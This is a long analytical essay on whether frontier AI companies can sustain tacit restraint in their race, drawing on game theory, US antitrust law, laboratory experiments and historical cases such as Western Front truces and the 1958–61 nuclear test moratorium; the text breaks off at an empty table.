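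The heads of three rival companies replied to the essay within nine hours. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared, Altman agreed at half past twelve on the need to pace the frontier, and Hassabis wrote in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan.

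Altman did promise to match Anthropic on evaluators. Anyone could later check whether OpenAI had let evaluators in and what they could see, and by the end of November critics were complaining that its arrangements fell short. There was no similar way to check whether a company had paced frontier development, because no one had said what pace would be too fast.

Musk's later comment may have been more informative than his endorsement. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. A developer trying to make its rivals complacent would be unlikely to say this. The comment suggests that Musk expected companies to restrain deployment while their internal capabilities kept rising.

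Altman gave more detail a few days later. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough, before any reinforcement learning run it expects to make a model substantially more capable. Altman accepted that such steps would slow OpenAI down. An evaluator inside the company could check whether the safety cases exist, but whether they are strict enough is a matter of judgement.

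On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the limits would rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI said that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

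The statement also said that the September training pause had hurt OpenAI competitively. But OpenAI was repairing its security at the time, which even a company determined to race might have had to do. Altman and Brockman argued that a developer that slows down alone cannot know whether others are doing the same, but they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI's promise to publish its perplexity figures is firmer, although outsiders can't verify them.

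The day after the statement appeared, Altman told a conference in Las Vegas that AI had accelerated sharply in 2026 and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). His remarks did not contradict the statement, because OpenAI had not specified a speed. But a rival trying to judge whether OpenAI was about to slow down would still have given the forecast some weight.

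Anthropic's delay of pretraining, which Amodei had announced on 30 November, was a stronger signal than any of these statements. The delay set Anthropic back immediately, and the company also moved staff away from capabilities work, which should hurt a developer most if it is racing. But the signal was mainly about Anthropic's own caution, and rivals could learn little from it about whether Anthropic would keep holding back if they held back too.

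### How much trust is enough

Signals matter because they change how much rivals trust one another. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh calculate this effect when racing is so dangerous that each rational firm wants to stop if the other does. As before, an irrational firm never stops, and each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay.

The following calculation uses the values from their charts and an average delay of 2, where one unit of time is the average wait for a disaster during a race. If both firms stop at once, each gets 10. If both race forever, each expects 1.18. A firm that stops first expects 3.24 against a rational rival, which will stop when the news arrives, and 0.74 against an irrational one. If p is the chance that the rival is rational, stopping first is worthwhile when

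3.24p + 0.74(1 − p) ≥ 1.18, and hence p is at least about 0.17.

Less trust is necessary if the firms expect to stop at the same moment. The temptation is then to keep racing until there is proof that the rival has stopped, which is worth 5.45 if the rival is rational and 1.18 if it is not. Stopping on time is better when

10p + 0.74(1 − p) ≥ 5.45p + 1.18(1 − p), and hence p is at least about 0.09.

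These two thresholds divide trust into three zones.

| Chance that each firm gives its rival of being rational | Trust | What happens if both firms are in fact rational |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Low | Both race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 12% | Intermediate | Both may stop at once, or both may race forever |
| 30% | High | At most a 24% chance that both race forever |
| 50% | High | At most a 4% chance |
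| 80% | High | At most a 0.3% chance |

With low trust, rational firms race because the risk of stopping alone is too high. With intermediate trust, they can stop together, but neither will stop first. With high trust, a firm that expected its rival to keep racing would rather stop first, which makes endless racing unlikely. The upper limit on its probability falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational, so modest gains in trust can lower that limit substantially.

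The thresholds are low here because racing is disastrous and stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, stopping first would require p to be at least 0.38. The intermediate zone would disappear, and every equilibrium with p below 0.38 would be a race until disaster.

Trust cannot fully replace information. With the original values, racing forever would remain an equilibrium even between firms certain of each other's rationality if news of a stop took more than 15 units of time on average to arrive.

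Trust also doesn't help against a rival that really is irrational. If each firm gives the other a 50 per cent chance of being rational and these beliefs are accurate, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one of them will never stop. In the model, that firm eventually causes the disaster whatever the other does.

A firm that never intended to stop could have made most of the 2026 statements, so they should not have raised p by much. Stopping is better evidence, because in the model an irrational firm would never stop. Real pauses are weaker evidence than a stop in the model, since companies can start again and a racer may pause to repair its systems.

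### Why American law keeps restraint tacit

A contract with inspections and penalties would be the clearest way to build trust, but it is risky under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Felstead explains that Section 1 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits for competition against their harm. But they usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal per se, condemning it without considering its justification. They might treat a joint promise not to develop or release products the same way.

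A safety argument might not save such an agreement, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the dangers are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not their customers. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

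Tacit restraint avoids this problem because Section 1 requires an agreement. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993), the Supreme Court described how a few firms can keep prices high by recognising their shared interests and watching one another. The Court said this practice, which lawyers call conscious parallelism, was "not in itself unlawful". Firms can probably also lawfully watch and respond to each other's pauses, though the case concerned cigarette prices rather than research.

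Parallel behaviour can still help to prove a hidden agreement. Courts look for additional evidence, known as plus factors, such as conduct that would be against a firm's own interest unless its rivals did the same. Tacit restraint fits that description by definition, since a developer gives up a commercial gain partly because its rivals do. Many costly signals fit it too. Judges know that firms in a concentrated market may act this way without agreeing, so they generally want further evidence, such as private communications. Developers that hold back therefore have a legal reason not to discuss their restraint with each other.

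A public statement can lead to legal action even if no rival has agreed to anything. In 2004 Valassis, one of two American publishers of the coupon booklets that came with newspapers, was in a price war with the other. On a call with investors, its chief executive explained in detail how Valassis would raise its prices and stop pursuing its rival's customers, and warned that the price war would resume if the rival did not do the same. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, treated this as an invitation to collude. It relied on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair methods of competition and does not require an agreement. Valassis settled in 2006 and promised not to invite collusion again.

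To be as clear as possible, an AI developer might announce that it would train no model above a certain size until March if two named rivals did the same, and that it would resume at once if they did not. This would give rivals a focal point, a condition and a threat, and would closely resemble what Valassis said. Anthropic's June offer to slow down if others verifiably did so was also conditional, but it didn't specify a date, limit or rival, and it depended on verification that did not exist.

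The comparison has limits. The FTC thought Valassis had no legitimate reason to tell investors so much about its future prices, whereas AI developers have good reasons to tell the public and governments how they handle danger. And because Valassis settled, no court decided whether the FTC was right.

Altman said in September that developers did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. He was right about the measures he had in mind, such as independent auditors and safety cases, which each company can adopt by itself. Amodei mentioned legal difficulties when discussing common limits on progress, which are harder to set without an agreement.

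Felstead analyses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how the companies commit themselves.

| Form of the pause | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
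| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Moderate, because one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| The developers sign a formal agreement | High, because a court may treat it as illegal per se |
| A statute requires developers to stop at a set threshold | Largely absent, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

### The cartel charge and the case for a safe harbour

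Some critics think the law is right to be suspicious. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would benefit established companies at the expense of new ones, which would struggle to meet the costs of regulation. According to Inc. Russia, Altman said the main problem was finding a way to slow down that did not look like collusion or let the largest developers use regulation to close the market. He also thought some people might be using real dangers, knowingly or not, to argue for concentrating control of AI in a few companies.

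In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A leader's call for everyone to slow down is a weak signal of restraint, because the leader keeps its lead if everyone complies. The leader gives up more if it slows down alone.

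David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, proposed a test like this on the day the essay appeared. Berkowitz reports that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, people would know the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies control the rules meant to restrain them. Anthropic's later delay partly meets this test, because the company gave up time while rivals kept training. The delay does not rule out regulatory capture as a motive, since a company could accept a six-week delay in the hope of getting rules that protected it for years.

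The two proposals of 30 November face different versions of the charge. OpenAI wanted developers to agree on the limits among themselves, which is closer in form to a cartel. Amodei wanted a law that would let public agencies or licensed third parties block the training or release of a model. A law would largely remove the antitrust problem, but established companies would try to influence its terms.

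A safe harbour is a rule that protects specified conduct from legal liability. The argument for one is that present law permits tacit restraint but discourages the commitments and inspections that would make it reliable. Felstead suggested that the Justice Department and the FTC, which had opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, could say when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. Their guidance would not bind state attorneys general, who can bring their own cases. Congress could give firmer protection, but he saw no sign that it would act soon.

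Felstead opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow one, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. For example, it might protect only pauses that followed a failed safety test and that an independent body had verified, and leave any discussion of prices or customers illegal. Developers could then state their limits, conditions and penalties openly, so their restraint would no longer be tacit.

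## The number of developers, unequal positions and outsiders

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all train models at or near the frontier, and several Chinese companies are not far behind. Most of the calculations above involve only two developers. A lull among five or more can end as soon as any one of them stops holding back, and the developer with the least to lose is the most likely to do so.

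### Why more rivals make restraint harder

Economists usually show the effect of numbers with firms that set prices. Suppose that n equal firms charge the same high price and together earn 1 per period, so each earns 1/n. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market and earns 1, until they notice and start a price war in which nobody earns anything. If they notice after one period, a firm does at least as well by holding back when

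(1/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, and hence δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

If they notice only after k periods, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Firms | Each firm's share | Lowest discount factor if rivals notice after one period | Lowest discount factor if rivals notice after four periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.97 |

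Each additional firm reduces every firm's share of the profit from restraint, while the reward for undercutting stays the same. Among five developers, one that advances alone could likewise take customers from four rivals instead of one. It could not take them all at once, because it needs chips to serve them, so this reasoning probably exaggerates the temptation to advance.

Trust is also harder to sustain among more developers. If a developer thinks that each of four rivals is independently 80 per cent likely to hold back, it should expect only a 41 per cent chance that all four will. False alarms also become more likely. If each developer has an independent 5 per cent chance per period of wrongly appearing to defect, the chance of at least one false alarm per period rises from 10 per cent with two developers to 23 per cent with five.

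*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) examines how the number of firms affects collusion. It reviews earlier laboratory experiments and reports new ones with two, three, four and five firms under the same rules. Players chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose, so colluding meant producing less. The main benchmark was the Nash output, at which no firm can gain by changing only its own production.

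The table compares their results with the theory for an example market, in which the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 1 to make. Total output is 49.5 if the firms collude fully and 99 if they compete until the price equals the cost. The thresholds apply when firms punish a defection by returning to the Nash output forever.

| Firms | Nash output in the example | Lowest discount factor for full collusion in the example | What Huck and colleagues found |
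|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 0.53 | Some collusion |
| 3 | 74.3 | 0.57 | Output near the Nash level |
| 4 | 79.2 | 0.61 | No collusion; output typically at or above the Nash level |
| 5 | 82.5 | 0.64 | The same as with four |

Collusion disappeared even though the theoretical threshold for it hardly rises. Moving from the Nash output to full collusion would also raise profits more for four firms (56 per cent) than for two (12.5 per cent). The difficulty therefore seems to be less the temptation to cheat than getting several people to hold back at the same time without discussing it.

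More practice does not seem to help larger groups sustain collusion. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods, and none of those with four firms became permanently collusive. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews several other studies in which collusion declined as the number of firms grew. In one of them, however, collusion among managers did not differ significantly between markets with two and three firms, and managers may resemble the people running AI companies more than students do.

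In most of these experiments, players could not communicate with each other or punish a single rival. A firm that responded to a defection by producing more also hurt the firms that had held back. AI developers can speak publicly and can aim some responses at one company, such as hiring its staff. They also face a shared danger that was absent from the experiments.

### How market structure affects a dangerous race

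*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that its AGI will cause a catastrophe. If the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

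Firms race once there are more than a critical number of them, even though building AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that succeeds. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had raced.

Suppose, for example, that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it if all goes well, but has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe worth −60 to every firm. Building it is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 to a firm, while letting a rival build it is worth −0.2 × 60 = −12. If someone is going to build AGI, each firm would rather do it itself, although they would all be better off if nobody did.

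This looks like a stag hunt, because a firm sure that its rivals would stop would get 0 by stopping and −4 by going ahead. But a firm without rivals could take its time. If it reduced the chance of a catastrophe below one in seven, building AGI would become worthwhile again, so a joint halt might tempt one of the firms to resume cautiously.

In the economists' model, a firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly gives its competitors a reason to slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. Anthropic's delay might work this way, but on 4 December it was too early to tell.

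More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources can also make AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms put some of the resources into safety work. Above that number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

An earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), models players who compete by pushing a dangerous activity further, without knowing the point beyond which it threatens them all. In this model, two players are enough to create the danger, and additional players reduce it. This is probably because each player then has a smaller chance of winning, and so less to gain from taking the risk. Players in the later paper instead divide resources between speed and safety.

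### What leaders and laggards have to lose

Developers also differ in how much they gain from restraint. In the price-setting example, a firm with share s of the market needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s. Four equal firms each need 0.75. If their shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the largest needs only 0.6 but the smallest needs 0.9. Restraint therefore depends on the smallest firm, which has the least to lose from a breakdown.

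A small AI developer may lack the computing power to take over a leader's customers, so it may be less tempted to break restraint than the example suggests. But it has little to lose when restraint ends if it doesn't earn much from its current models.

Leaders have more to lose, but a long enough lead can tempt them to race too, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

A leader might instead offer a laggard something in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models two states that accumulate discoveries in AI. In every period, each state decides whether to fund research, which may produce a useful discovery, an accident that harms the two states, or both. Any discovery may be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then benefits in every later period, and the loser is harmed.

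Under the proposed bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either breaks the bargain, both start racing. As long as the bargain holds, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. Both also benefit from fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting.

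If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will accept the bargain or give up on its own. If they are worth more, it will keep doing research however far behind it is. The bargain may then work only if the gap is moderate, because a close laggard prefers to race for its good chance of overtaking, and a distant one poses so little threat that the leader stops sharing.

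In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. The laggard would break it at a gap of one, and the leader would break it at a gap of three or more. Losing the race carries a penalty of 4 in every later period. When Stafford and Trager reduce this penalty to 1, the leader has less to fear from a race and refuses to share at any gap. Higher stakes can therefore make this kind of cooperation easier.

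The bargain can survive secret research by the laggard. If transformative AI is a long way off, or accidents are likely or damaging, the laggard does better to accept the leader's discoveries than to fund its own research. Paying the laggard money can fail where sharing technology works, because the leader would have less reason to keep paying as the gap widened, and the laggard would start racing before the payments stopped.

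This bargain would reduce the number of racers without slowing the leader. It would also be hard to reach tacitly, because the laggard has to know what it will receive and what it must give up. AI companies publish some research and release some older models, and laggards can learn from these without promising anything. But the bargain requires a leader to stop sharing when a laggard resumes work at the frontier, and no company has announced such a condition.

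### How long leaders can wait for outsiders

Some developers may keep advancing no matter what the leaders do. They may think the danger is imaginary, as does Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years before leaving to found his own company. Others may have a government that wants them to catch up, or may make their money elsewhere and use free models to attract customers. A company can also be an outsider in only one respect. Meta, for example, released one model during the August lull but delayed another.

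In Polborn's model, all the players choose the same level of dangerous activity in equilibrium, even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels are possible. An outsider at the frontier could therefore undo everyone else's restraint. An outsider that is far behind has less influence, at least until it catches up.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same pressure on companies, which risk losing market share to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for more testing. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the report notes that there is little evidence about how well these work in the long term.

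Open-weight models make restraint harder to sustain. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify them. A developer cannot recall such a model if rivals object, and rivals cannot easily punish the developer by cutting prices if it already gives the model away. Once an open-weight model matches one that the leaders have withheld, the leaders are giving up revenue without keeping the capability from anyone.

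Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the estimate also roughly indicates how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, though the gap may have changed since January.

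The table shows how long followers would take to reach the leaders if they kept advancing at the frontier's earlier speed.

| What the leaders do | Four months behind | Seven months behind | 14 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop completely | 4 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| Advance at half speed | 8 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| Advance at three-quarters speed | 16 months | 28 months | 56 months |

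A complete stop of six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay, would use up about a fifth of the average lag. Leaders can therefore stop for that long and stay ahead without any cooperation from outsiders. They probably could not do so for a year unless the outsiders also slowed down.

These times may be too short. Followers learn from the leaders' research and model outputs, and would have less to learn from if the leaders stopped. For a similar reason, Gan assumes that a follower needs twice as long to catch up as the length of the lead. Epoch's estimate also compares only released models, and the leaders have more capable unreleased ones. However, a leader can still lose customers to a follower that matches only its released models.

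Chip restrictions can lengthen the wait. American export controls already limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, so a Chinese company that advances slowly may be unable to go faster. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that Amodei's plan for pacing includes strict limits on chip exports. President Trump, by contrast, has rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

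Restraint among American companies can begin without Chinese companies, but the leaders must expect to be able to resume before the followers catch up. If each leader plans to resume shortly before the other leaders do, however, they are close to a game with a known last period, in which restraint unravels from the end.

### What investors want

In September 2026 Homeland Security Newswire wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were competing to dominate the market before selling shares that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. It doubted that commercial rivals would hold back in those conditions, although scientists had done so in 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, set limits on early genetic engineering.

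Anthropic no longer has to prepare for a sale, and the money it raised in November can pay for a long delay. But its shareholders can now sell on any trading day, and a lower share price would raise the cost of raising more money or paying employees in shares.

Pressure of this kind works like a lower discount factor. If executives see a one-in-four chance each period that investors will force them to abandon restraint, their effective discount factor is at most 0.75. In the price-setting example, a factor of 0.75 is just enough to sustain restraint among four equal firms but too low for five.

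Company structure can weaken shareholders' pressure to race. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so other shareholders cannot force him to race or stop him from racing.

Selling shares to the public may also make a company's claims of restraint easier to believe. Under American securities law, shareholders can sue a company that misleads them about something important, and a false claim to have postponed a major training run might qualify. A listed company has many more shareholders who could sue. Anthropic was already listed when it announced its delay, so it took a greater legal risk than it would have as a private company.

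Investors are likely to be least patient with a company that is behind. Homeland Security Newswire gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result.

### Experiments with an idealised AI race

In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, described earlier, each player earned 1 in a round if both played safe and 2 if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and gained half a step on the other, who earned 0.6.

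The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and tied players split the prize. A player who won or tied risked a setback that would wipe out all of their earnings. The probability of that setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe.

The table shows what each player could expect to earn in a race of nine rounds, the average length. The last column gives the share of unsafe choices that people made from the second round onward.

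| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against a rival who is always safe | Unsafe once against a rival who is always safe | Unsafe choices people made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 109 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 103 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 99 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, players did slightly better if both were always unsafe, so there was no real dilemma. At 60 and 90 per cent, they did far better if both stayed safe. But a player needed to be only half a step ahead to win the whole prize, so a single unsafe round could be enough if the rival did not respond. This may help explain why people were no more careful at 90 per cent than at 60. A real developer would rarely win everything with so small a lead.

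The clearest pattern was that the 338 players responded to each other's choices. In a version of the analysis without interactions between variables, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had been unsafe in the previous round. Players who began unsafely also tended to remain less safe. A separate test of players' willingness to gamble did not predict how they played.

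The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. It was statistically significant in only one of the main regressions, where it applied when both players had just been safe. In a simpler regression, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe, though this result was not significant at the usual level.

If executives resemble these players, one company's defection could quickly spread to others, and visible restraint might spread too. The experiment is weak evidence of that because the analysis shows associations, not causes. The players were also strangers competing online for a bonus of at most £5, while an AI company's staff can object to a decision and its executives have years to regret a bad one.

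In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to language models (*Humans Are More Diverse*). The table shows how often five of the models chose the unsafe option when playing in pairs.

| Maximum risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
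| 90% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Pham and colleagues also tested two Claude models. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the unsafe option 22 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose the unsafe option when the maximum risk was low and almost never did when it was high. Choices varied more from person to person than most models' choices did from race to race.

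Larger groups did not produce a steady increase in unsafe play.

| Players in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4 nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 83.7% | 16.2% |
| Four | 87.0% | 26.8% |
| Five | 84.0% | 21.9% |

These figures do not isolate the effect of the number of players, because the payoffs also changed with group size. When everyone played safe, each player earned 0.33 per round in a group of three, earned nothing in a group of four, and lost 0.2 in a group of five. Pham and colleagues ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and had no matching two-player races.

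Some models may not have understood the game. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. When Pham and colleagues told models to act as an executive, the share of unsafe choices differed by 50 to 98 percentage points between the most and least risk-seeking versions of the role. A model's play in this game therefore depends heavily on the role in its prompt, and is poor evidence of how a company with its own investors, staff and rivals would behave.

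## Tacit restraint in war, arms testing and markets

Soldiers, governments, railways and petrol sellers have all shown restraint towards their rivals without a contract enforceable in court, and with far more at stake than participants in laboratory games. How long this restraint lasted seems to have depended largely on what each side could see of its rivals' actions and how fast it could retaliate.

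### Quiet sectors of the Western Front

During the First World War, soldiers in some trenches avoided killing the men opposite as long as those men did the same. Ashworth (1980), in *Trench Warfare 1914–1918*, described this "live and let live" system using letters, archives and interviews with veterans. Some truces stopped all shooting, while others covered only mealtimes or places both sides treated as safe. Some began because both sides fetched food at the same hour. Others began when heavy rain made fighting almost impossible and neither side fully resumed it afterwards.

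At first soldiers also arranged truces by shouting or signalling across the lines. Their commanders banned talking to the enemy, court-martialled several soldiers and punished whole battalions, so later truces had to be tacit. Competition law has a similar effect on restraint between companies.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, interpreted these truces as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between small units, typically battalions of about a thousand men. In his account, a battalion gained by weakening an enemy it might later have to fight in a major battle, but both sides preferred quiet to constant shooting. Restraint could last because the same units faced each other for long periods, so a battalion that broke a truce could expect retaliation.

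The trenches were often only a few hundred yards apart, so each side could see and hear most of what the other did, while senior officers further back could not. Soldiers exploited this by firing at the same targets at the same times every day, which looked aggressive to those officers but did the enemy little harm. One unit kept a coil of enemy barbed wire and sent in a piece whenever senior officers wanted proof of a patrol.

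Soldiers retaliated quickly and often excessively, returning two or three shots for every one. Snipers also showed their skill without hurting anyone, for instance by shooting a hole in a cottage wall. Enemy artillery was harder to punish because it stood well behind the line. Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, recount that infantry under shellfire had their own gunners shell the enemy's infantry, who then pressed the enemy's gunners to stop.

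Battalions moved in and out of the front line about every eight days, but the men leaving explained the local rules to their replacements, so a truce could outlast any one unit's stay. But Northcott and Alexandrova cite Ashworth's estimate that truces held only about a quarter of the time, and overwhelmingly between ordinary units rather than elite ones.

Axelrod blamed the collapse of the system on raids, in which 10 to 200 men attacked an enemy trench to kill or capture the soldiers in it. British headquarters ordered raids partly to show the French that the British were doing their share. Soldiers could not fake a raid, because headquarters expected either prisoners or casualties. They also could not make raids predictable, as they had with shelling. Men who had been raided did not know whether another raid would follow, and headquarters could order a large raid in return, so retaliation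 no longer died down.

Northcott and Alexandrova think this account gives raids too much weight. Most of the front had no truce even before raids became common, and truces also ended because of friction between front-line and other troops, or because one side began tunnelling under the other. They add that the soldiers understood reciprocity and that the prisoner's dilemma cannot explain why some sectors had truces and others did not.

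The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a more basic objection in *Methodology as ideology* (2008), arguing that the soldiers were generally not in a prisoner's dilemma because holding fire immediately reduced their own risk. Shooting from a trench gave away a soldier's position and invited return fire. In a later piece for Good Authority, Gelman added that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get soldiers to shoot, and credited the political scientist Joanne Gowa with making the same point in 1986. Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner’s Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005) took up an early version of his argument and concluded that the fighting needed explaining rather than the restraint.

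They disagree partly because Gelman is considering a soldier deciding whether to fire today, while Axelrod is considering a battalion that may have to fight a stronger enemy next month. Timing also matters, since return fire within seconds could count as either an immediate danger of shooting or very fast retaliation. The artillery's behaviour supports Gelman, because artillerymen could shoot most safely and showed the least restraint. His account explains less well why soldiers answered one shot with three, when each shot exposed them again.

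If Gelman is right, the quiet sectors do not meet the definition of tacit restraint, because the soldiers gave up nothing by holding fire. The soldiers would resemble two developers who find racing so dangerous that neither would race even if the other held back. On both accounts, though, much of the pressure to fight came from superiors who did not face the same danger.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

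In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty. Each made public declarations and relied on those of the others.

The Soviet Union had tried this alone in March, when it announced that it would stop testing and asked the others to follow. It had just finished a long series of tests, so it gave up little by stopping. The Americans and the British went on with their planned tests, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September.

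In August President Eisenhower had offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union did the same. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union tested on 1 and 3 November anyway. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold back for the time being. A grim trigger strategy would have ended the lull in that first week. Instead, no more Soviet tests followed, and the lull lasted almost 34 months.

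Each side could detect large explosions in the other's territory from the radioactive debris, the pressure waves in the air and the tremors in the ground. Small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes, and the negotiators in Geneva never agreed on how many inspections would settle doubtful cases. Preparations for a test were even harder to detect.

The line between testing and not testing was also less clear than it looked. In 1960 and 1961, scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, secretly carried out about three dozen experiments that set off tiny nuclear reactions, each releasing less energy than a pound of ordinary explosive. Eisenhower had approved them on the grounds that they were not weapons tests. The Soviet government might have disagreed had it known about them. "No tests" is the kind of all-or-nothing limit that Schelling thought rivals could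 settle on, but they still had to agree on what counted as a test.

A country could punish another only by resuming its own tests, and the declarations left it largely unclear when it would do so. In August 1959 the Soviet Union promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. On 29 December Eisenhower announced that the American moratorium would expire two days later. After that, the United States considered itself free to resume, but promised to give notice first. It did not test for the next 20 months, although notice was all it had promised.

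France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960 and three more by the end of April 1961. France might have shared what it learned with the United States, its ally, and the Soviet Union warned in May 1961 that further French tests could force it to resume testing. The Soviet Union could also argue that France was one of the "Western powers" in its own promise. Yet the moratorium lasted more than 18 months after the first French test, so testing by an outsider did not end it at once.

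On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, citing the French tests and the tension over Berlin, where the Wall had gone up that month. It set off the first explosion two days later. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest explosion anyone has ever set off.

A series of this size must have taken months to prepare. Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in his memoirs that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told weapons scientists on 10 July that they would test again in the autumn. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would mainly help the Americans and would endanger the talks still going on in Geneva, and Khrushchev publicly rebuked him over dinner. By Sakharov's account, Soviet scientists had at least seven weeks to prepare before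 the Americans learned of the decision. How much work they had done before July is less certain.

| Date | Step | Days since the meeting of 10 July |
|---|---|---|
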